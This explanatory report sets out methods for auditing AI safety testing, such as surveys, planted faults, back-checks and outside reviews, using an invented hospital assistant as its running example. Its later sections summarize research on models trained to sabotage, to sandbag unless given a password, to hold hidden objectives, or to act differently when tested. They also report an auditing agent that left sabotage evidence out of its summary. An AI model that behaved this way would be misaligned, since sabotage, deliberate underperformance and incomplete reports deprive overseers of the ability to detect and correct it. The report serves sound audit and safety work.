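Employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, doubt that anything will change, want to protect their pay or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. A written statement from the company that staff may speak freely to the auditor addresses the worry about confidentiality. The auditor should promise not to pass on names, but should also explain when that promise would not hold, such as when a patient is in immediate danger.

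Questions about particular events work better than questions about attitudes, because the auditor can check the answers against the logs. Testers could be asked:

- What was the last problem you found that might have delayed a release? Whom did you tell, and what happened next?
- Which test would you have run if you had had two more weeks?
- Has anyone asked you to reword a finding? What did it say before?
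- Who on your team has delayed a launch, and how are they doing now?
- Did anyone talk to you about this interview beforehand? What did they say?

An auditor could ask a decision-maker when a test result last changed their mind, and what they knew about a specific fault when they approved the release. If the decision-maker can't name a result that delayed or changed a launch, either the products have been very good or the tests don't affect the decision.

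### Survey everyone else

A survey reaches people whom the auditor has no time to interview, and it can include questions that researchers have developed about psychological safety. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines this as a shared belief that the team is "safe for interpersonal risk taking". In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety also showed more learning behaviour, such as asking for help and talking about errors. This association doesn't prove that psychological safety caused the behaviour.

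Existing questions need some rewording. The University of South Carolina's *Psychological Safety Assessment and Action Framework* draws on Edmondson's scale and includes the statement "It is safe to take a risk on this team." An AI tester could easily take that to be about releasing dangerous software. Duke Health's *Psychological Safety Culture Survey Technical Report* (2025) has a statement that is easier to adapt, about whether it is difficult to speak up about a problem with patient care. Staff could say how far they agree with statements such as these:

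- It is difficult to speak up here if I see a problem with a system we are about to release.
- If I report a serious problem, someone with the power to act will look into it.
- I know how to report a problem without going through my own manager.
- In the past year, I have left out or toned down a problem because of how people might react.

The first two statements separate fear from futility, which need different remedies. Protection from retaliation would do little for a tester who thinks nobody will read the report. In the reporting model, fear raises c, what the tester personally loses by reporting, while futility lowers b, the credit or satisfaction the tester gets from reporting. HSJ reports that staff whose job is to help NHS workers speak up name both as barriers. In an NHS staff survey, only 49.8 per cent of respondents were confident that their organisation would address their concerns.

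Survey results by team are more useful than a company average, which can hide a team whose members are afraid to speak up. But in a team of four, a manager may guess who wrote what. The auditor can withhold results for teams with fewer than, say, eight replies and interview their members instead.

Anonymity may not be enough for the last statement, which asks people to admit to something. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues, tested a stronger protection on workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The survey automatically recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes", a method the paper calls hard garbling. A manager who sees a "yes" can't tell whether the worker gave it, so a worker who did complain can deny it.

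When asked directly, 1.5 per cent of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 per cent sexual harassment and 9.9 per cent threatening behaviour. Hard garbling raised those rates by 290, 271 and 45 per cent respectively. Neither removing information about workers' teams nor trying to build rapport increased reporting. Testers face different dangers from garment workers, but the result suggests that an ordinary survey that finds few complaints may be missing many more.

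The auditor can correct for the false answers. If the survey turns a share g of "no" answers into "yes", and a share y of the recorded answers are "yes", the estimated true share is

r = (y − g) / (1 − g)

Suppose the survey changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20 per cent and records 12 "yes" answers from 40 staff. The recorded share of "yes" answers, y, is then 0.30, and the estimated true share, r, is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5 per cent, which is five people. With so few staff, the random changes could easily move the estimate by six people in either direction. The method therefore suits a company with hundreds of staff involved in testing, or one that repeats the survey and combines the results.

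An older technique asks respondents to randomize their own answers, for instance by tossing a coin in private and saying "yes" if it lands on heads. Frightened respondents can ignore the coin and say "no". *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) concludes that, in theory, the technique therefore works no better than asking directly. In the paper's laboratory experiments, hard garbling outperformed direct questions.

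### Why zero complaints can mean safety or fear

A team that reports no problems may have none, or its members may be afraid to report them. If a frightened team meets ten serious problems a year and reports each with a probability of 5 per cent, it will make no reports in about 60 per cent of years (0.95^10). Its record for those years will look the same as that of a team with no problems.

Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes Edmondson's earlier study of detected errors in eight hospital units. Nursing teams with better leadership had higher rates of detected medication errors, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected, probably because their members were more willing to talk about mistakes. An observer who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results visited the units and found large differences in openness. A nurse on one team told Edmondson, "you're never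 afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another team in the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

Eight units are a small sample, but the study gives a reason not to reward teams for filing few reports. The auditor can instead compare a team's complaints with its test logs. If the logs contain many serious faults and nobody complained when some were left out of the slides, the team's members more likely feared complaining or thought it pointless than felt safe to speak up. A team that freely reports minor problems but never a serious one also deserves a closer look.

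Staff may also be raising concerns outside the official reporting system. Boeing had an online reporting system, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the concerns into the company's safety system. An auditor who counted only the online reports would have missed most of the concerns.

### From twelve releases to a rating

Suppose the auditor has traced the invented company's 12 launches. In the table, a launch has a "fixed date" if the company announced the date to customers before testing began.

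| Release | Fixed date | Days asked for / given | Serious findings | Intact | Softened | Missing | Limit or scope changed after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10 / 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | Yes | 15 / 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | No | 10 / 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | Yes | 20 / 10 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Limit |
| 5 | No | 8 / 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 6 | No | 12 / 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |
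| 7 | Yes | 15 / 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 8 | Yes | 10 / 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 9 | No | 10 / 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10 | Yes | 20 / 9 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Scope |
| 11 | No | 15 / 15 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 12 | Yes | 12 / 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The decision-maker received 22 of 35 serious findings intact (63 per cent, against a target of 90). Testers got 113 of the 157 days they asked for (72 per cent, against a target of 80). The incentive map already showed that several people lose money when a launch slips.

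Of the two late changes, the one in release 10 meets the criterion. The team stopped testing handwritten records after poor results, but it also blocked the product from accepting them, and the hospital's own safety officer agreed in writing. The change in release 4 fails because the chief product officer raised the limit on wrong doses fivefold two days after the assistant had failed the old one, and gave no reason. The company therefore fails all four criteria.

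Most of the losses were in launches with a fixed date, where 9 of 20 findings arrived intact, compared with 13 of 15 in launches with a flexible date. All five launches with a missing finding had a fixed date, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the date made no difference. The flexible launches just missed the 90 per cent target, and one more intact finding would have put them above it.

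Fixed dates may not be the cause, because those launches also had more findings on average, so the product managers had more to fit on a slide. The editing history shows that product managers made 9 of the 11 cuts and softenings in that group, and two of them told the auditor that they were trying to keep the slides short. Yet they kept several cosmetic faults while cutting a finding about a doubled dose. The auditor can't prove that the $25,000 bonus explains this, but letting testers write the slide on serious findings would help whether the product managers were protecting a bonus or saving space.

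The board had agreed beforehand to call the process "ineffective" if it failed the first criterion or at least three of the four. The first page of the auditor's report could read:

> We rate the testing process ineffective. Thirteen of 35 serious findings were softened or missing when the launch decision was made. Eleven of these came from six launches with fixed dates. One omitted fault, a doubled dose of blood thinner, is still in the product. We told the chief executive and the chair of the board on the day we found it.

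The report then gives the original and final wording of the worst cases, the explanations the auditor couldn't rule out, the records the auditor couldn't get, and a few changes, each with a named person and a date. Managers may correct factual errors and attach a reply, but the report goes straight to the directors, who should discuss it with the auditor without managers present. Six months later, the auditor samples new launches to see whether the changes worked. Boeing's panel asked for measurements of whether the company's reforms had worked, and Boeing produced none.

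### A shorter version for a small buyer

A clinic with 30 staff that buys the assistant has no internal auditor and may have bought only three AI tools. It can do a useful check in a day or two.

The clinic should choose a reviewer who did not ask for the tools and does not work for the person who did. This could be a partner in the practice, or a manager from a neighbouring clinic in exchange for the same favour. The reviewer writes a one-page incentive map showing who wanted each tool, who ran the trial and whether the supplier offered anything for a quick decision, such as a discount with a deadline. With only three purchases, the reviewer can check them all rather than a sample, comparing the trial notes for each with what the owner saw before signing.

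The clinic can't read the supplier's test logs, but it can ask some pointed questions:

- Who tested this version, for how long, and who paid them?
- What did you decide not to test?
- Which known faults remain, and how will you tell us about new ones?
- Has a test result ever made you delay a release?

US bank regulators, including the FDIC, recognise that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods. They still expect banks to understand how a purchased model is designed and how well it performs, and to keep checking its results. Their guidance excludes generative AI, but the advice is sensible for the clinic too. If a supplier won't answer questions, the clinic can test more itself, use the tool only for low-risk work or buy a different one.

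With only six users, the reviewer should talk to each of them privately, because they would know that answers to an anonymous survey could be traced to them. The reviewer should ask what has gone wrong and whether they told anyone, and can report the results to the owner on a single page.

### How people could defeat the audit

Charnock and colleagues point out that a predictable schedule gives developers time to curate documents. An auditor can make it hard to alter the records by choosing the launches at short notice and copying the logs and editing histories directly from the company's systems. This doesn't help with findings that nobody wrote down. Charnock and colleagues also warn that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see, in which case an auditor can learn about them only through interviews.

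Companies can coach interviewees. Some Boeing employees said the company's lawyers had briefed them before the panel's interviews. Such a briefing may only explain people's rights, but the auditor should ask what it covered. Coached answers are harder to sustain when the auditor asks about a particular fault on a particular day, especially if the auditor has the log and has talked to a former employee. The audit will fail if everyone stays silent and no record exists.

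Managers can also satisfy the criteria without improving anything. Once they know that the auditor counts missing findings, they may put every finding in a 300-page appendix. The auditor can counter this by asking decision-makers what they knew, but managers will find other tricks, so the auditor should change some of the checks each time. Managers can also distort surveys by pressing their teams for good scores. The Health Foundation advises against making safety-culture surveys mandatory and notes that a single survey, used alone, is only a snapshot.

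Legal privilege is harder to overcome. It generally allows a company to keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if they were made for legal advice. If the lawyers commission the audit, the company may be able to withhold the report from courts, regulators and most of its own staff. One defense of this is that the company might not commission an audit without the protection. The board can at least insist in advance on receiving the full report and on telling staff the rating and the planned changes. It can also ask the auditor to keep factual findings separate from legal advice. These steps won't inform outsiders if the directors prefer secrecy.

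Tracing also starts from what the testers found, so it can't detect what they missed. If they never looked for dosing errors, the logs contain none, and the company still gets a good rating as long as every recorded finding reaches the decision-maker. Interviews may reveal a test that someone wanted to run, but to measure what the testers miss, the auditor has to test them on faults that someone else already knows about.

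## Measuring missed risks with planted faults and repeated tests

An auditor can estimate how much testers miss by planting faults and counting how many they find. Software engineers have done this for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) describes a method that Mills introduced in 1972, in which one member of a testing team puts errors into a program and another looks for them. The share of planted faults that the testers find is their detection rate, which can be used to estimate how many real faults they missed.

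### Estimating how many faults remain

The company that makes the hospital's assistant could plant 20 faults in a test version. One might make the assistant read 0.5 mg as 5 mg, and another might make it drop an allergy from a long list. The testers find 12 of the 20, along with 30 faults that nobody planted. Their detection rate is 12/20, or 0.6. If they find real faults at the same rate, the estimated number of real faults is

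30 / 0.6 = 50

so they have missed about 20.

Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 0.39 to 0.78. Dividing the 30 real faults found by each end of this interval gives a total of about 38 to 78, so the testers may have missed between about 8 and 48. If they had found 48 of 80 planted faults, the estimated total would narrow to between about 43 and 61.

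The auditor should also include cases without faults, because a tester who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 AI models computer-chip designs to review, some correct and some with bugs. GPT-4.1 missed only 1.8 per cent of the bugs but rejected 58.8 per cent of the correct designs. Testers should get credit only for describing the actual fault. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74 per cent of the faulty designs but correctly explained what was wrong in only 41 per cent.

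Someone also has to confirm that each planted fault is real. In six of Mahmud's supposedly faulty designs, the logic was sound and they failed only because of a quirk in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to miss.

### Are planted faults as hard to find as real ones?

The estimate assumes that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. If testers find 60 per cent of the planted faults and 30 real ones, the estimate is 50 real faults in total, of which they missed 20. But if they found only 40 per cent of the real faults, the total is 75 and they missed 45.

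Planted faults are often easier to find than natural ones. According to the research that Aurigemma and Panko review, people tend to plant simple faults and may not think of some kinds that occur naturally. The method has given good estimates of how many easy errors remain, but poor estimates for difficult errors.

Mahmud compared how often reviewers missed real and planted bugs in 42 chip designs. Each design had one version with a real bug, which an AI model had introduced while trying to write correct code, and another with a small planted change, such as a swapped operator. The 12 reviewers missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews but the planted one in only 9 of 504. An estimate of missed real bugs based on the planted ones would have been about a third of the true number. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to spot because they often change a single visible symbol, while real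 ones sit in code that a model generated to look right.

The difference may also depend on whether a person or a program does the checking. In an earlier study with planted spreadsheet errors, some checking programs did about as well as individual people. Aurigemma and Panko instead used errors that students had made by accident. People found these about as often as planted ones, but the two programs in the study were almost useless. These were not the programs that had done best in the earlier study, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, an auditor should be wary when an automated tester does well on planted faults, especially if its developers could practise on similar ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) warns that bug-finding tools can be tuned to planted bugs without getting better at finding real ones.

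One remedy is for the auditor to restore a real bug that the company fixed last year, preferably one that testers missed and a customer discovered. But the company's files contain only faults that somebody eventually noticed, so the ones hardest to find will still be absent. The estimate of 20 missed faults is therefore more likely too low than too high.

Auditors can also estimate missed faults without planting any, by having testers examine the same version independently and counting how many of the same faults they find. If one tester finds 24 faults and another finds 20, including 12 of the first tester's 24, the second tester seems to find about half of all the faults. If 20 is about half, the total is about 40. Together the testers have found 32, so about 8 remain.

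According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), this approach needs at least four inspectors to give suitable estimates. It also works badly if the testers share a blind spot or a motive for avoiding certain tests. For example, if they all avoid handwritten records because the product manager dislikes bad news about them, their findings will overlap heavily and the estimate of missed faults will be too low.

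### Following a planted fault to the launch decision

The auditor checks whether the testers found and recorded each planted fault, and whether the decision-maker heard of it in time. Of the 20 planted faults, the testers might find 12 and put 10 in their report, while the slides for the final meeting include only 6. The testers would then have detected 60 per cent of the faults, but the company would have surfaced only 30 per cent to the decision-maker. Better testing would not help with the four faults that were in the report but left out of the slides.

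One advantage of planted faults over real findings is that the auditor decides how serious each fault is before anyone has a reason to argue about it. A product manager cannot later persuade the auditor that a tenfold dosing error was a minor formatting problem.

Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit in a similar way. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and reports on the models. A human researcher then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs, and classified all five correctly.

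The agent's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. But it left that evidence out of the overall summary, probably because the conversations contained so much milder misbehaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. So a summary can omit a serious finding even when nobody benefits from the omission.

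The exercise was easier than a real audit might be, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did and the researcher knew that some of the models might be saboteurs.

### Does a launch date change what testers find?

To find out whether an approaching launch date affects testing, the auditor can prepare 20 pairs of faults matched for type and severity, such as tenfold errors in the doses of two similar drugs. For each pair, the auditor tosses a coin to decide which fault goes into a project due to launch within two weeks and which goes into one at least three months from launch.

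If the testers find 9 of 20 faults near a launch and 16 of 20 far from one, the difference suggests that pressure affects their work. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.05, meaning that if launch dates made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 20.

The coin toss makes the two sets of faults comparable, but projects near a launch may still be more complicated or have less experienced testers. The auditor can reduce this problem by planting faults both early and late in the same projects. However, testers may know a system better by the end, which would hide some of the effect of pressure. The auditor should also spread the faults over many projects. If all 20 late ones were in two projects, one tester's illness could explain the whole gap.

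Small experiments can miss moderate effects. If the share of faults found fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the auditor would need roughly 80 to 90 faults in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. A company with dozens of product teams might manage that in a year, but one with four releases a year would need much longer, and its staff and methods would change in the meantime.

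Even a clear gap doesn't show which kind of pressure caused it. Testers near a launch may have too little time, or they may fear the reaction to bad news. The auditor could arrange for a random sample of late projects to get all the testing days their testers ask for. If those testers find more faults, lack of time was at least part of the problem. If they don't, the auditor should look harder at bonuses and at who has been pressing the testers for a good result.

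### Exercises with hidden objectives

AI researchers have run more elaborate versions of the planted-fault test, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and then ask people who do not know what it is to find it. In an exercise that Anthropic reported in 2025, four teams investigated a model trained to exploit weaknesses in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered it. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 95 per cent.

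A human team can do such an exercise only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent solved it in 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. A second type of agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in other models. Anthropic had also used the original challenge to develop the first agent, so the 13 and 42 per cent figures may be too high.

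AuditBench contains 56 models, made by implanting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent when it also had the most effective tool, which generated many varied prompts. A stronger investigator would probably do better.

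The way researchers implanted a behaviour greatly affected the detection rate. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A company could therefore improve its detection rate by planting faults that are easier to find. Someone who gains nothing from a high rate should design the faults.

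*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make the exercise harder. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging.

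The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three innocent models. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, and classified two correctly. Coin tosses would have got 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate a detection rate. The false accusations still show why such exercises need innocent models, since a team that expects to find sabotage may see it in every model.

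In all these exercises, the investigators knew there might be something to find. The results therefore show how well they can search, but not how hard they would look in routine testing just before a release deadline.

### Keeping planted faults secret and safe

To measure testers' ordinary effort, the auditor has to plant faults that testers don't recognise as planted. Quality staff at the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, submitted 973 fake cases between 2015 and 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). These included blood with a known alcohol content, fingerprints from volunteers and bullets from known guns. Analysts completed 901 of the cases and recognised 51 as fakes. The quality staff belong to a separate division that reports directly to the laboratory's executives.

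Small details revealed that some samples were fake. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* reports that the handwriting on the blood forms was often more legible than a police officer's. Once, several fake samples with nearly consecutive case numbers ended up in the same rack. An analyst recognised a gun from the police property room because it "smelled familiar". An AI tester might likewise suspect a planted fault if a patient record has no typing errors, or if someone outside the product team has just changed the code. After each exercise, the auditor should ask the testers which faults they suspected were planted and analyse those separately.

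The laboratory also has to keep its fake evidence out of real investigations. For example, staff make fake cartridge evidence with guns that have no history in the national ballistics database, so that the evidence can't link an innocent owner to a crime. An AI company has to be at least as careful, because a planted dosing fault could hurt a patient. The auditor should plant faults only in a separate copy that the company's systems will not release, and have two people outside the testing team keep a list of the faults. Before launch, someone should compare the files due for release with a clean copy.

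To find out whether a planted fault reaches the decision-maker, the auditor has to keep secret that it was planted until that person has recorded a decision. The auditor then reveals this straight away, before the company acts on the decision or engineers waste time trying to fix the fault.

It is safer to plant the fault in the test material than in the system. The auditor replaces one of the assistant's summaries in the testers' batch with an incorrect one. This takes little work and is easy to undo, but it shows only whether testers notice a mistake in front of them, not whether they would have chosen the records that reveal it.

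Testers may resent secret tests, especially if managers use the results to punish them. An AI company can announce that it plants faults, and roughly how many, while keeping their locations secret, as the researchers in Gujarat did with back-checks. It should use the results to judge the testing process rather than individual testers. If bonuses depend on the detection rate, testers will spend their time hunting for planted faults and will have a financial incentive to get a leaked list of them.

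A tester may also mistake a real danger for a fault the auditor planted and ignore it. Testers therefore need a rule to treat every fault as real until the auditor tells them otherwise.

### How many results to back-check

Planted faults show what testers overlook, while back-checks, in which someone independent repeats part of a test, show whether the results they report are right. If a share f of all passes are false, the chance that n randomly chosen checks include at least one false pass is

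1 − (1 − f)^n

If 29 per cent of an AI company's passes were false (the Gujarat figure), ten checks would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 5 per cent were false, the chance would be 40 per cent. The table gives the chance for other cases, assuming that the checker always recognises a false pass.

| Share of passes that are false | 10 checks | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
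|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 97% | more than 99% | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | more than 99% | more than 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 95% | more than 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 95% |

If n checks find no false passes, the true share of false passes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. That limit is about 5 per cent after sixty clean checks but about 30 per cent after ten, so ten clean checks are weak evidence that a team is reliable.

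By the end of 2018, toxicologists at the Houston laboratory had completed 381 fake blood cases and its firearms examiners had completed 25, and neither group had reported a wrong result. Because the firearms examiners had completed fewer cases, the upper limit on their error rate is higher, at 12 per cent compared with about 0.8 per cent for the toxicologists. Both limits apply only to cases like those in the exercise, and the first 317 blood cases used just five alcohol concentrations.

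The checker should repeat some tests exactly and redesign others. Exact repetition can reveal made-up results, careless marking or a lucky run, but it also repeats any weakness in the original design. If the company tested only 500 records for an error that occurs once in a thousand, a second test of 500 records will probably find nothing either. To find out whether the first tester picked convenient records, settings and prompts, the checker needs the freedom to choose different ones.

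Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument for randomly changing whatever an agent is supposed to observe and checking whether the agent reports the change. They thought back-checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. An AI system may hardly change between versions, so a lazy tester can copy last month's results and still match the back-check. A planted fault would reveal the copying because last month's results wouldn't include it.

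### Results just under a limit

A company's existing results may show a cluster just under a limit, like the one in Gujarat's pollution reports. To look for it, the auditor can divide each score by its limit, so that results from different tests are comparable, and count how many fall just below and just above 1. The auditor should decide how close to 1 a result must be to count before looking at the scores. If 16 results are within 10 per cent of the limit and 13 of those are below it, the split is suspicious, because 13 or more would fall below only about 1 per cent of the time if either side were equally likely.

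Results can cluster just under the limit for innocent reasons. Engineers may stop improving a system once it passes, or the records may cover only released systems and leave out every version that failed. The auditor therefore needs the scores of every version the company tested, including those it abandoned.

The auditor can then use new questions to repeat the tests that scored near the limit. If engineers improved the systems until they just passed, most of the new scores should stay near the limit. If many of them cross it, someone probably chose the best of several runs, adjusted the marking or invented the numbers. The auditor may be able to tell which from the test logs, but in each case the original results understated the risk.

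### Comparing findings with later incidents

Once people are using a system, the auditor can compare what goes wrong with what the testers reported. Hospitals might report 20 dosing incidents in a year. In six of them, the decision-maker had known about the fault and accepted the risk. In four, the testers had found the fault but it was missing from the slides. Seven involved kinds of records that the testers had examined without finding the fault, and three involved handwritten notes that nobody had tested. Training the testers might help with the seven, but not with the four where the fault was missing from the slides.

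The 20 incidents cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because the list leaves out faults that testers found and the company fixed before they could cause an incident. Testers who found 95 per cent of all faults could still have missed most of those that later caused incidents.

Many incidents also go unreported. A doctor may correct a wrong dose without telling anyone, and a patient's decline may never be linked to a summary. Companies define incidents differently, so their counts may not be comparable. Reports also increase with the number of users and their willingness to complain, so a company that makes reporting easier can look more dangerous than one that ignores its customers.

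A random sample of real use avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on complaints. If the assistant made 3 dosing errors in 3,000 summaries before release and 12 in 3,000 afterwards, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4 per cent of the time. But the testers may not be to blame, because hospital records may be messier than the test records, or doctors may use the assistant in ways the company never expected.

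The system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work by Kissane and colleagues in which raters compared automated audit conversations with matched conversations from real use and judged the audit conversations less realistic 95 per cent of the time. A model that notices the difference could behave well in the audit and badly in the hospital, even if its testers worked hard and reported everything they saw.

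### Separating weak skill from bad incentives

Testers can have a low detection rate because they don't know how to find faults or because they have little reason to try. Medical researchers have separated these explanations by testing the same doctors twice. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes a method in which an actor visits a doctor, posing as an ordinary patient, and researchers later present the same case in a test the doctor knows about.

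*Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* reports that village and township doctors handled 81 per cent of cases correctly in the open test, but only about 36 per cent when they saw an actor they believed was a real patient. Since the doctors knew what to do in most cases, more training would probably not close the gap. According to *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, such comparisons can help show whether poor care comes from a lack of knowledge, poor incentives or both.

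An auditor can tell AI testers that a test contains 20 planted faults and give them enough time to look, and can also plant similar faults in their normal work without warning. The table shows how four hypothetical teams might do. Each number is out of 20, and the fourth column shows how many of the faults planted near a launch were reported to the decision-maker.

| Found in open challenge | Found without warning, far from launch | Found without warning, near launch | Reached the decision-maker | Likely problem |
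|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | Weak skill or poor tools |
| 17 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Little time or reason to look, even without a deadline |
| 17 | 16 | 9 | 9 | Launch pressure |
| 17 | 16 | 16 | 6 | Loss of findings after testing |

Real results will be less clear-cut, and a team can have several of these problems at once. Most people work harder in an open test than on an ordinary day, so a small gap is normal. Even a large gap doesn't prove that rewards caused it, because testers may have too much other work.

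An ordinary back-check or a comparison with incidents cannot show whether a false pass came from lack of skill or from incentives, because incompetence and carelessness can produce the same result. A cluster of results just under a limit points more towards incentives, since errors from lack of skill would normally fall on both sides of the limit.

The most direct test of incentives is to change only the incentives, much as when the same audit firms in Gujarat worked under two sets of rules. An AI company could choose half its testers at random, replace their launch bonus with a fixed payment of the same average value for six months, and keep planting faults in everyone's work. If the testers without the launch bonus report clearly more of the faults, the bonus was part of the reason faults went unreported.

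## Outside reviewers and their own incentives

An internal auditor can trace findings and plant faults, but the company employs the auditor, and its directors can keep the report to themselves. A hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant may never hear about the report. An outside reviewer may be able to tell the hospital what went wrong, and the company can't fire the reviewer or deny them a promotion. A reviewer who has worked with several developers can also recognise when one tests less thoroughly than the others.

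Employees who investigate their own company risk more than outside reviewers do. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees involved in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The three published a letter answering allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public statement. Their involvement doesn't prove that they were fired for it, but colleagues with unwelcome findings may wonder whether they were.

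### How the incentive problem returns

Developers usually have a lot of control over outside reviews too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies hold the models, data and logs, so they largely decide what reviewers assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees. The paper adds that developers have reportedly limited what evaluators can learn about a model and demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times.

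The choice of reviewer can matter as much as the quality of the review. Suppose the hospital's assistant has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers has an independent 70 per cent chance of catching it. If the supplier hires one at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of a clean report. If it hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance rises to 66 per cent (1 − 0.7^3). A supplier that knows which reviewer is lenient can hire that one alone, as the factories in Gujarat did.

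Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on a reviewer. A paid reviewer who reports a fault may lose the next contract, which is part of the cost of reporting (c in the reporting model). An unpaid reviewer can lose access to the company's models, and perhaps also donors who fund work that requires it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) cites Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might end their access, even if nobody censors them.

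Adan and colleagues set three conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence. They must be able to run and repeat the tests. They also need enough continuity to assess systems over time. A reviewer who is completely free to publish could still fail the last condition if the developer can cut off access next month.

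### Evaluation by invitation

On 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI announced a preview of its GPT-5.6 models, METR (2026) published an evaluation of the most capable one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given METR both the final version of the model and one without the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning. It also supplied instructions for setting up its harness and answers to a questionnaire about its safety claims. This access addressed two common weaknesses of outside tests, because METR could study the model without refusals interfering and did not have to guess how to get the best performance from it.

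METR disclosed at the top of its post that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. A right of approval can influence a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who expects an objection may leave a sentence out of the draft. Lawyers have a fair reason to check for trade secrets. The case for having a communications team approve a safety finding is weaker, because its job includes protecting the company's image.

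Invited evaluators have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for several reasons. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger often depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. The attack on Hugging Face began during an internal test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so no examination of the finished model could have prevented it. Apollo Research wants to work as an embedded evaluator and therefore gains if developers accept its argument, but the facts of the attack support that argument.

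### Testing by governments

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so neither loses a client by reporting a serious fault. They still depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and developers can help decide how the findings become public. For example, OpenAI reported the UK institute's ten-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex in its own system card.

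A government may have influence that a private evaluator lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says that the company showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. The government asked OpenAI to start with a small group of trusted partners, and the company did so, although it wanted to make the models widely available. METR had no comparable power to ask for a slower release.

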